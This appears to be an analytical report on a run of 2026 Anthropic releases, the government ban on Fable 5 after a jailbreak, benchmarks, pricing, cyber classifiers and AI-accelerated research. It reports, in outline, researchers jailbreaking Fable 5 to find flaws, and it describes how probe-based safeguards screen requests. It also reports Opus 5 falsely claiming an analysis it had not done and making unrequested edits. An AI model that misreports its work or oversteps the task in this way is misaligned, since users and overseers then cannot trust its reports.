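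The finished Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to ThreatCluster. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It also opened a reporting program on HackerOne, a platform where researchers submit security flaws, and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

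Anthropic assumes that people will find some jailbreaks. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request in this margin, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. Anthropic considered all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June minor, and nobody had found a universal one.

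On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on capability gain, because weaker models did equally well, and low on breadth, because it unlocked only one kind of behavior. If officials had accepted the framework in June, they would have found it hard to justify a recall based on the jailbreak alone. But the companies drafting the framework are also the ones it would protect from a recall. Capability gain is also measured against existing tools, so the same jailbreak scores lower as other developers release stronger models, even if it could do just as much harm.

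### The debate over licensing

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, the White House had issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that set up a voluntary process for reviewing new models. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes an earlier draft, under which a developer could ask officials whether the review applied to its model and could let them and selected partners look for flaws before launch. President Trump postponed the signing in May after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called him. Sacks reportedly raised the concern that voluntary review could become a licensing system.

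The final order states that it does not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes. That limit applies only to actions taken under the order, and Commerce acted under export law. A Just Security commentary published shortly before the ban predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any permitting scheme without plausible statutory backing. Commerce could cite a statute, though it fitted poorly, and Anthropic complied the same evening.

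Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the order had not gone through an interagency review, but said that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). His defense of the procedure does not show that the order was necessary.

Anthropic's earlier statements provide a better argument for the government. A week before it released Fable 5, the company was still saying that the necessary safeguards did not exist, and within days of the launch, researchers at one of its Glasswing partners had bypassed the model's safeguards. An official who knew only this had good reason to act quickly and investigate afterwards. This would justify a short pause, but it is a weaker defense of 18 days of controls, because Anthropic had publicly described the government's account and responded to it on the first evening.

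Critics objected mainly to the lack of rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. It added that outsiders could not tell whether safety was the real motive, given the administration's bad relations with Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) thought the "chaotic" ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

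Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* similarly asks Congress to write a clear standard and define each agency's role. It concedes that a statute cannot stop a future administration from acting differently, but argues that companies could cite the standard and courts could enforce it.

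Other critics saw a licensing system taking shape. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the voluntary program was really an involuntary preapproval regime, citing the Fable 5 ban and the limits OpenAI had placed on GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In August the Center for American Progress wrote that the ban had made the framework voluntary "in name only". In October Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare, also called the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers could share those models with foreign governments.

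The letter formally required a license for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days. The argument that developers face licensing in practice is about what they must do when no such letter is in force, and Mythos 5 offers some evidence for it. Anthropic no longer needed a license once the controls ended, but in announcing their end it wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on which further partners could have the model. An unpublished framework has a similar effect on other developers, because a developer that cannot tell whether its model is covered will probably ask officials first.

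However, the system did not cover every new model. Anthropic announced Sonnet 5 on 30 June, while the two stronger models were still off the market.

### Sonnet 5

Sonnet 5 became the default model on the Free and Pro plans, so many more people would encounter it than would choose Fable 5. It was also available on the Max, Team and Enterprise plans and to developers. Anthropic presented it as a model for doing tasks with tools such as browsers and terminals. Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) described this as a bet that business customers would soon use AI less for chat and more for delegating tasks.

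The results below come from Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5, except for three Opus 4.8 scores (SWE-bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and GDPval-AA v2), which come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026).

| Test | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (difficult software fixes) | 63.2% | 58.1% | 69.2% |
| CursorBench (tasks from a coding tool) | 61.2% | 49% | 63.8% |
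| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 57.4% | 46.8% | 57.9% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work, rating) | 1618 | 1395 | 1615 |
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 79.5% | 55.0% | 96.7% |

Sonnet 5 closed almost all of the gap to Opus 4.8 on expert questions and a little under half of it on software fixes. On office work the two models were effectively tied, with ratings three points apart. Sonnet 5's 223-point lead over Sonnet 4.6 means it would win about 78% of comparisons between them. In mathematics Sonnet 5 was still well behind Opus 4.8.

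Sonnet 5 scored 80.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 67.0% for Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic ran Sonnet 5 at xhigh effort and Sonnet 4.6 at high, so the higher setting may account for some of the improvement. *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 5 AI model with coding, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's competing mid-priced model, scored about 4% higher than Sonnet 5 on this test.

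Anthropic also corrected a launch-day chart for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, because the original used a simpler method that underestimated Sonnet 5. In the corrected chart, Sonnet 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8. According to the system card, the two models are about equally accurate at the same cost per task. Sonnet 5's lower price per token therefore did not clearly make it better value for this kind of search.

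#### Low cyber capability

Anthropic did not deliberately train Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity tasks. In one test, models with their safeguards off tried to turn known flaws in Firefox 147 into working exploits. Sonnet 5 produced none in 250 attempts, and Sonnet 4.6 also produced none. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, Mythos 5 built 132 complete exploits, Opus 4.8 built two, and both Sonnet models built none.

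On Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, where models look for new flaws in open-source software, Sonnet 5 reached the second-highest grade on two targets, while Opus 4.8 never got past the middle grade. But on CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known flaws, Sonnet 5 scored 52.7%, below even Sonnet 4.6's 65.2%. Overall, the results support Anthropic's decision to give Sonnet 5 the same kind of cyber safeguards as Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5's stricter ones.

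Those looser safeguards do not by default block requests to find software flaws. Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to do this, and their report had led to a ban. This difference makes sense only if the risk depends on how well a model finds and exploits flaws, which is why Anthropic's comparison with weaker models mattered so much to its case.

#### The introductory price

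Anthropic released Sonnet 5 at an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The price was due to rise on 1 September to $3 and $15, the same as Sonnet 4.6, but on 10 August Anthropic made the introductory price permanent.

Sonnet 5's new tokenizer raises token counts by about 30%, according to the documentation that Willison quotes. Input that cost $3 on Sonnet 4.6 would have cost about $3.90 on Sonnet 5 at the planned price, and costs about $2.60 at the permanent one. Customers therefore pay about 13% less for the same text instead of about 30% more. Sonnet 5 may still cost more per task if it works for longer, as The Decoder warned at launch. The system card's cost charts for FrontierCode and CursorBench use the planned $3 and $15 rates, so they overstate Sonnet 5's cost by 50%.

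### The effect on the summer's releases

Axios, The Decoder and Deutscher do not report that the ban influenced Sonnet 5's release date. The Decoder comes closest, writing that the ban "hangs over" the launch and that Anthropic was eager to prevent similar worries, but this concerns how Anthropic presented the model rather than when it released it. The system card gives a GDPval-AA rating as of 17 June, so Sonnet 5 was probably ready for outside testing within five days of the ban. Its release also fits the usual interval between Sonnet models. Anthropic could still have moved the date by a few days to have something new to sell, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

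Because of the ban, the public could use Fable 5 on only 27 of the 45 days before Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July. It was available on four days in June, the last of them cut short, and 23 in July. Customers who waited for it to return through another company's cloud service had it for fewer days. Anthropic also lost 18 days of the customer data it planned to use to make Fable 5's classifiers more precise.

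## 24 July: Opus 5, close to Fable 5 at half the price

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, 23 days after Fable 5 returned. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that it "comes close to the frontier intelligence" of Fable 5. Opus 5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5 and the same as Opus 4.8. It became the default model on the Max plan and the strongest model on the cheaper Pro plan.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article in The Batch, lists four things customers had disliked about Fable 5: false alarms on harmless science questions, its absence from most subscription plans, its price, and its 30-day data retention rule. Opus 5 improved on all four and has no retention rule.

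### Results against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

Outside organizations ran six of the eight tests below. The CursorBench scores come from The Batch, and the other results come from Anthropic's system card. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's strongest model at the time.

| Test | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-Bench v0.1 (technical command-line tasks) | 43.3% | 21.1% | 33.8% | 34.4% | Harbor |
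| FrontierCode 1.1, Main subset | 53.4% | 46.5% | 53.5% | 47.5% | Cognition |
| CursorBench 3.2 (tasks from a code editor) | 70.0% | – | 70.5% | – | Cursor |
| SWE-bench Pro (difficult software fixes) | 79.2% | 69.2% | 80.0% | 64.6% | Anthropic |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a desktop computer) | 70.6% | 55.7% | 66.1% | 62.6% | Anthropic |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 30.2% | 1.5% | – | 7.8% | ARC Prize Foundation |
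| GDPval-AA v2 (office work, rating) | 1861 | 1593 | 1747 | 1736 | Artificial Analysis |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 26.0% | 17.0% | 17.4% | 18.1% | Zapier |

On the two tests that Anthropic ran, the GPT-5.6 Sol scores come from other published results.

Frontier-Bench has 74 tasks in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 team built it as a harder successor. Anthropic also ran it with different software around the models and got 44.4% for Opus 5, 18.7% for Opus 4.8, 33.7% for Fable 5 and 37.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the software differed, scores from the two runs are not comparable, but in both runs Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score and beat Fable 5 by about 10 points.

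Fable 5's safeguards probably account for part of that lead. In Anthropic's run, the classifiers flagged requests in 26% of Fable 5's trials and passed them to Opus 4.8, compared with 4% for Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 scored its usual 18.7% on the flagged trials, Fable 5 scored about 39% on the rest, which would cut Opus 5's lead from 11 points to about 5. This estimate assumes the flagged tasks were no harder than the others. Customers get Fable 5 with its safeguards on, so the published scores are the right ones for choosing a product, but they overstate how much better Opus 5 is as a model.

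CursorBench is closer to daily programming. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, takes the tasks from real sessions in its product. Epoch AI describes them as ambiguous and spread over several files. In one, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, the model receives only an error trace and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the model has to notice. Opus 5 finished half a point behind Fable 5. A developer's blog post, *Opus 5 Does Fable 5's Job for Half the Price* (2026), attributes the gap to noise between runs. That seems right, and the two models are also effectively tied on FrontierCode and SWE-bench Pro.

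In OSWorld 2.0, a model uses a mouse and keyboard to operate a live Linux desktop, with up to 500 steps per task. Opus 5 succeeded on the first attempt 70.6% of the time, 15 percentage points more than Opus 4.8. Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to grade the tasks that needed a model as judge, so an independent run would be useful.

The most surprising result was on ARC-AGI-3, where a model plays turn-based games without being told the rules or the goal, and is scored on how efficiently it plays compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 30.2% for Opus 5, almost four times GPT-5.6 Sol's, and the run cost less ($20,700 against $25,100). In one game about reflections, Opus 5 worked out equations for where each piece would land and cleared all eight levels in 294 actions. The result is a very large improvement over Opus 4.8, but it does not show whether Opus 5 or Fable 5 is better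 at unfamiliar problems, because the foundation had refused to test Fable 5 under the 30-day retention rule. In *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance*, The Decoder doubts that so large a lead will appear in everyday use.

Opus 5 leads Fable 5 by 114 points on GDPval-AA v2, a test of office work, which means it would win about 66% of comparisons between the two. It also solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Human graders gave its solutions 42 points out of 42, and the gold-medal cutoff was 29. The Olympiad took place nine days before the launch, after the model's training data ended.

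Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 is "substantially stronger" than Opus 4.8 "across the board" is overstated. On Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks involving tools such as office and online-shop software, Opus 5 scored 80.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 79.9%. On OfficeQA, which asks for calculations from old Treasury documents, the scores were 78.1% and 77.6%.

Opus 5 scores high on legal work but leaves most tasks incomplete. Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, grades each task in its benchmark against a long list of criteria. On tasks that Harvey keeps private, Opus 5 met 94.1% of the criteria but met all of them on only 11.7% of tasks. In Anthropic's own run on the public tasks, it met almost the same share of criteria but met all of them about twice as often, on 23.6% of tasks.

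Overall, Opus 5 and Fable 5 were about equally capable. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, Opus 5 scores 61, Fable 5 60, GPT-5.6 Sol 59 and Opus 4.8 56 (*Opus 5*, 2026). Artificial Analysis tested Opus 5 before release in cooperation with Anthropic. Anthropic's internal index puts Opus 5 less than a point ahead of Mythos 5, well within the margin of error. In September, Kryukov and Petrov's *Agents on Rails* (2026) reported a separate test on tasks in Rails, a framework for building web applications. Opus 5 had led that test alone until Fable 5.1 matched it, with 58 successes in 63 runs.

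### List price and cost per task

At list price, a large programming job in which the model reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $30 on Fable 5 and $15 on Opus 5. Opus 5 also has a fast mode that runs at about 2.5 times the normal speed for twice the price, so the same job would cost $30.

Every Opus 5 rate is half the matching Fable 5 rate, including the rates for text read from a cache, so the saving is exactly half only if both models use the same number of tokens. The table below compares their average cost per task on three benchmarks, with Opus 5 at max effort. These costs also show roughly how many tokens Opus 5 used relative to Fable 5.

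| Test | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Saving | Opus 5's token use relative to Fable 5's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | $17.32 | $8.23 | 52% | 5% lower |
| Intelligence Index | $2.75 | $2.03 | 26% | 48% higher |
| AA-Briefcase | $22.30 | $17.79 | 20% | 60% higher |

Cursor calculates its averages by applying each model's published prices to the tokens it used. The two models used about the same number of tokens on Cursor's tasks, so customers would save the full 50%. AA-Briefcase, the subject of Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026), simulates projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. Opus 5 did much more work than Fable 5 on these projects and lost most of its price advantage, but it also rated higher, at 1720 against 1574. If Opus 5 needed 48% more tokens for the job above, the job would cost about $22 instead of $15.

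A model with a lower list price can cost more per task. Artificial Analysis found that Sonnet 5 at its planned price, 40% below that of Opus 4.8, would have cost more than Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.54 per task on the same index, less than Opus 5, and scored only two points lower.

Customers can reduce the cost by lowering the effort setting. At high effort, Opus 5 still beat Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, with a rating of 1606, and wrote 33% fewer tokens than at max. At medium effort, it passed 24% of AutomationBench, more than any other model at any setting, and cost $0.89 per task, less than half as much as Fable 5. On Frontier-Bench, Fable 5 needed about $28 per attempt to reach its best score and Opus 5 needed about $8.50 to match it, according to figures read off Anthropic's chart in the developer's blog. That is a saving of about 70%, although Fable 5's frequent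 fallbacks lowered the score that Opus 5 had to match.

More effort can also make the result worse. Opus 5 scored best on FrontierCode at medium effort, and its score fell above high effort because it began to make changes nobody had requested. Cheng-Yuan Lee, a developer of the benchmark, posted an example on X, which The Decoder reproduced. Opus 5 changed a single character on low effort, but on xhigh it made the same fix and also rewrote 34 surrounding lines. FrontierCode measures whether a project's maintainers could accept a change as it stands, so unnecessary edits lower the score. Anthropic found that a short instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the loss, but it reported the scores without that instruction.

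The Decoder also applies Lee's explanation to small drops at max effort on Frontier-Bench and on Artificial Analysis' coding index. Despite the similar name, Frontier-Bench is a different test, and Anthropic considers the drop there, from 44.4% at xhigh to 43% at max, to be noise. Even so, paying for max effort did not improve the score on that test. Anthropic's prompting guide recommends low and medium effort for many uses and xhigh as the starting point for coding.

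### Safeguards between those of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

In the launch post, Anthropic calls Opus 5's safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's, with stronger limits on a narrow range of cyber tasks. In the system card, Anthropic writes that they match Fable 5's with one change. These descriptions seem to conflict because they differ in scope. The launch post also covers biology, where Opus 5 resembles Opus 4.8. The system card's comparison is about cybersecurity, where Opus 5 uses Fable 5's classifier but allows one common kind of request.

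That request is to find flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. Opus 5 does this for everyone. It still blocks requests to find flaws in compiled binaries (the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software), conduct penetration tests (simulated attacks on a system) or write exploits. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the binary. The distinction is imperfect because attackers can also read the source code of open-source software.

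The check has two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes suspicious requests to a second AI model. The system then uses both results to decide whether to block. In Anthropic's tests, the check caught nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's safeguards did, and far more than Opus 4.8's. It also blocked much less defensive work, such as repairing known flaws.

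Anthropic expects Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. In its Frontier-Bench run, the share of trials with a flagged request fell by about the same proportion, from 26% to 4%. Ordinary programmers should therefore notice little difference from Opus 4.8, while someone trying to write an exploit should find Opus 5 about as restrictive as Fable 5. Security professionals can apply for exemptions through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

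In June, a report that Fable 5 could find flaws in software led to a government ban. Six weeks later, Anthropic offered everyone Opus 5, which finds flaws almost as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic relied on Opus 5 being much weaker at turning flaws into attacks and on the classifier blocking requests to do so. Willison noticed the connection to the ban on launch day and hoped that Opus 5's lack of training on exploits would keep the government from shutting it down.

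Opus 5 answers most of the biology questions that Fable 5 refuses. The Batch reports that biology and chemistry questions do not trigger fallback on Opus 5, but Anthropic still uses classifiers to prevent help with biological and chemical weapons. Opus 5 also replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology questions that Fable 5 blocks, so a biologist who paid for Fable 5 would often get an answer from the cheaper model.

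Blocked cyber requests on Opus 5 fall back to Opus 4.8, as they do on Fable 5. In Anthropic's tests of the model's behavior, the combined system scored slightly worse on some measures than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 5 was more reluctant than Opus 4.8 to help with misuse. Anthropic still considers the combination safer, because Opus 4.8 can do less damage if it complies.

### Overconfidence, false claims and endless checking

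Anthropic used AI tools to review about 1.5 million of Opus 5's attempts at tasks during training. It found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Most of these cases involved mathematics. On one cube-folding puzzle, the model's private reasoning shows that it guessed B because B seemed typical for such puzzles. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent, though it had not done that analysis. People who tried the model before release also reported that it made confident claims, some based on invented data, and later took them back.

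A user cannot easily detect this kind of error, because the explanation looks like real work. Anthropic's test for overconfidence did not detect it either. That test checks whether a model reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar command, and Opus 5 got a nearly perfect score.

Opus 5 also makes more false factual claims than Opus 4.8. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions without web access, Anthropic found that Opus 5 gave 11 percentage points more correct answers and 6 points more wrong ones, and declined to answer less often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports a hallucination rate of 50%, which *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* puts 14 points above Opus 4.8's. Artificial Analysis calculates this rate only from the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so Opus 5 gave wrong answers to about half of those questions, not half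 of all questions.

The third weakness is that Opus 5 can spend too long checking its own work. Anthropic's launch post advertises the model as much better at such checks and says it can be very persistent. In one Frontier-Bench task, it had to rebuild a machine part from a drawing it could not view, so it wrote its own image-analysis program to extract the shape. But in several of Anthropic's biology trials, including one on protein design, it spent hours on elaborate checks and ran out of time before finishing the task. Early users saw similar loops, especially at higher effort. Anthropic now advises developers to remove double-checking instructions written for older models, because they make Opus 5 check too much.

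It also tends to write too much. On HealthBench Professional, a set of clinical tasks, Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 before a penalty for long answers (73.4% against 70.3%) and lower after it (59.8% against 66.0%).

### When Fable 5 was still worth its price

For most programming and office work, customers had little reason to pay twice as much per token for Fable 5. The Batch suggests that Fable 5 may be worth using where factual recall matters, because it recalls more facts and hallucinates less, and that benchmarks may miss other differences. Customers with such work could test both models on it, ideally with Opus 5 at more than one effort level.

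Opus 5 was the better bargain only briefly. In the Rails test in September, Fable 5.1 matched Opus 5's accuracy, and Kryukov and Petrov found that it cost less to run even though it belongs to the more expensive tier. Later that month Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The company's *Claude Opus 5.5* says the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 and rates it level with Fable 5.1 for most purposes.

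## Explanations for the pace: Dianne Penn's remarks and the evidence

Dianne Penn, the Anthropic product leader who had warned in June that Fable 5's safeguards would block some harmless requests, gave Reuters an interview on the day Opus 5 came out. Jeffrey Dastin's article paraphrases her as saying that the release reflected a rapid pace of development. It quotes her as saying that Anthropic continues to "consistently deliver frontier intelligence" and to bring it to customers "as accessibly as possible with every model generation". In these quotes, she describes what customers get from each release but does not explain why the releases came so close together.

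Penn also advised customers to pick Opus 5 for value and Fable 5 for "days-long, very autonomous projects". The evidence for this advice is mixed. Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on the long simulated projects in AA-Briefcase. But Mythos 5 did better than an early snapshot of Opus 5 when Anthropic gave both a 24-hour project, with a $10,000 budget, to design 30 proteins that bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Of two Opus 5 runs, one produced 17 unranked designs and the other produced none and went silent for the last eight hours. There were only three runs, and Fable 5's biology safeguards would probably have blocked the same project, but this is the kind of long independent work Penn meant.

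Dastin's article includes no comment from Penn on how long Anthropic tested Opus 5, so it provides no evidence of whether the company shortened its testing.

Penn appeared on a podcast two days later. The topics listed in Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic's first technical PM on token maxing, the jagged edge* include how Claude became good at coding and an "eval-driven development loop", but not the release schedule. Her colleague Cat Wu, who runs product for the coding tool Claude Code, had spoken more directly about speed in April. Lenny's Newsletter's *How Anthropic's product team ships in days, not months* (2026) describes her team's shipping time falling from months to weeks and then to days. Wu was talking about product features, which a team can patch or withdraw the next day. A new model needs a training run and a system card, so her account is weak evidence about the intervals between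 models.

Three plausible explanations remain, and all three could be true. The release dates best fit the explanation that Anthropic developed several tiers at once. AI tools probably also helped by making its staff faster, but this effect is hard to see in the dates. Commercial pressure gave Anthropic reasons to launch early, though there is little evidence that it changed any particular date.

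### AI assistance in Anthropic's own work

On 4 June, five days before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which gives figures on the company's own use of AI. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

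The poll deserves some suspicion. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own and reviews developers' risk claims, criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. The March poll was larger, but respondents still had to guess how much they would have done without AI.

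The Opus 5 system card has a more useful figure for explaining the pace of releases. Anthropic writes that AI assistance is speeding up its work meaningfully, and substantially on specific, well-scoped tasks, but not enough for a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. It bases this on productivity estimates and on indicators of how much of its research uses AI, most of which it keeps private for competitive reasons. The measures showed no jump when staff began using Opus 5.

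The gain is mostly in engineering execution rather than research judgment, and the June figures show a similar split. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

To test models' judgment, Anthropic asked them what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

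#### Why eight times the code is less than twice the progress

Speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. If an engineer spends half of the working day on code and AI makes that half eight times as fast, the day's work as a whole gets done about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would at most double the engineer's output. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, makes a similar argument about Anthropic's code figure, though some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic itself reports that review is a bottleneck, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

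Computing power is another limit. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that researchers need computers to test their ideas, so faster researchers alone don't produce proportionally faster research. Ajeya Cotra also works at METR but was giving her own views. In her simple model, labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the rate at which algorithms improve is proportional to

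√(labor × computing power for experiments).

Making researchers four times as productive would then only double the rate of improvement in algorithms. A model's capabilities also depend on the computing power used to train it, which AI assistance does not directly increase. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. On those assumptions, the fourfold gain in the March poll would make overall progress about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. This calculation is crude, but it shows that the staff's large estimates and the system card's more modest finding can both be right.

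#### Why less than twice the progress still allows frequent releases

A gain well below twofold could still shorten the schedule a lot. If Anthropic did everything 1.5 times as fast and used the whole gain to launch earlier, an Opus model that used to take 60 days would take 40. Opus and Sonnet releases did not come much closer together, so Anthropic apparently did not use the gain that way. It may have used the gain to make larger improvements instead. Opus 5 was a much bigger step than Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were both on the long-term trend in Anthropic's own capability index, and Opus 5 was the first Opus model above it.

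The number of releases is also a poor measure of progress. None of the summer's models was much stronger than April's Mythos Preview. The changes for customers were mostly in access and price, which is close to what Penn said in the remarks Dastin quotes.

#### METR's later estimate

Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that its AI speeds up the company's research. Scientific American reports that skeptics see such claims as business strategy, and that Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, called recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors) a "hype train". METR carried out an outside check between August and October, spending 11 weeks on internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

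METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. That is short of doubling, as Anthropic had said in July, but METR's range allows for much higher and much lower figures.

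Readers cannot check most of the basis for this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is less favorable to Anthropic's July judgment, because METR thought it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

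The estimates also rose during the autumn. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) traces them from at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 system card in September to about 1.7 in a later card and about 1.9 with METR's data on unreleased models. He concedes that someone looking only at public models could see only one change in the rate, a step up at Mythos Preview.

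METR measured how fast capabilities improved, mostly on tasks with clear answers. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is easy to misread as twice as many releases.

### Several tiers in development at once

A company can spend many months on each model and still release two of them three weeks apart if it started them three weeks apart. Anthropic's documents show that its work on different models overlapped. Research staff were already using Mythos Preview when they answered the poll in March, before Anthropic released Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had an outside test result by 17 June, eight days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models, including "Model 2", which it discusses alongside Mythos 5.

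Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, which is the best clue to when the model was developed. Anthropic must have continued training it in May or later, so its development probably overlapped with the launches of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5. This is an inference, because the system card includes a date for the data but none for the training. Anthropic also used Opus 5 extensively in its own research before release, which makes it even less likely that the company started the model after finishing Fable 5.

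Overlap explains how Anthropic could launch three models in 45 days without rushing any of them, but not why the launches fell in the same few weeks instead of being spread over the summer. Models of the same generation may share data and training methods, which would tend to make them ready at about the same time. The cluster of Sonnet, Haiku and Opus launches in autumn 2025 fits that pattern, but two clusters are not much evidence, and Anthropic has not said that it plans releases this way.

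AI assistance may have made the overlap easier. Anthropic writes that its people are "both moving faster and covering a broader surface". If so, part of the gain would go into developing more models at once, with the interval between releases in each tier unchanged. The release dates fit this pattern, but testing the explanation would require figures on the staff and computing power used for each model.

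### Commercial pressure

Fortune (2026) reported on 5 June that Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public. A company about to sell shares benefits from the best models and fast-growing revenue. Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from an annual rate of $47 billion when it closed its May funding round to above $65 billion in July, an increase of at least 38%. The new models can explain only part of that growth, since Fable 5 was off the market for 18 days and Opus 5 arrived a week before the end of July.

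The planned share sale is therefore a possible motive, but no direct evidence shows that Anthropic chose a release date because of it. Opus 5 needs this explanation least, because it came after a normal interval for its tier. The sale could have mattered more for Fable 5, because Anthropic had no established schedule for the Mythos class and had to decide when its safeguards were good enough.

Competition from OpenAI and customers' complaints about cost may have influenced how Anthropic presented Opus 5, and perhaps the exact launch day, but they are unlikely to be why it built the model. Forlini reports that businesses and developers criticized Fable 5 for using so many tokens that they exhausted their budgets or ran up large bills. OpenAI had also promoted GPT-5.6, released on 9 July, as economical with tokens. Anthropic released Opus 5 15 days later and advertised it as a model "designed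 to be used every day" that works more efficiently than others. But customers could not have complained about Fable 5 before 9 June, and by then Opus 5 was probably well along. The price of Opus 5 was not a response to the complaints either, because Anthropic had charged the same rate for Opus since November 2025.

They had more time to influence the next release. On 1 September, 39 days after Opus 5, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and cut costs for some users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that this could be a new strategy, in which each launch must offer a smarter model and also address customers' complaints.

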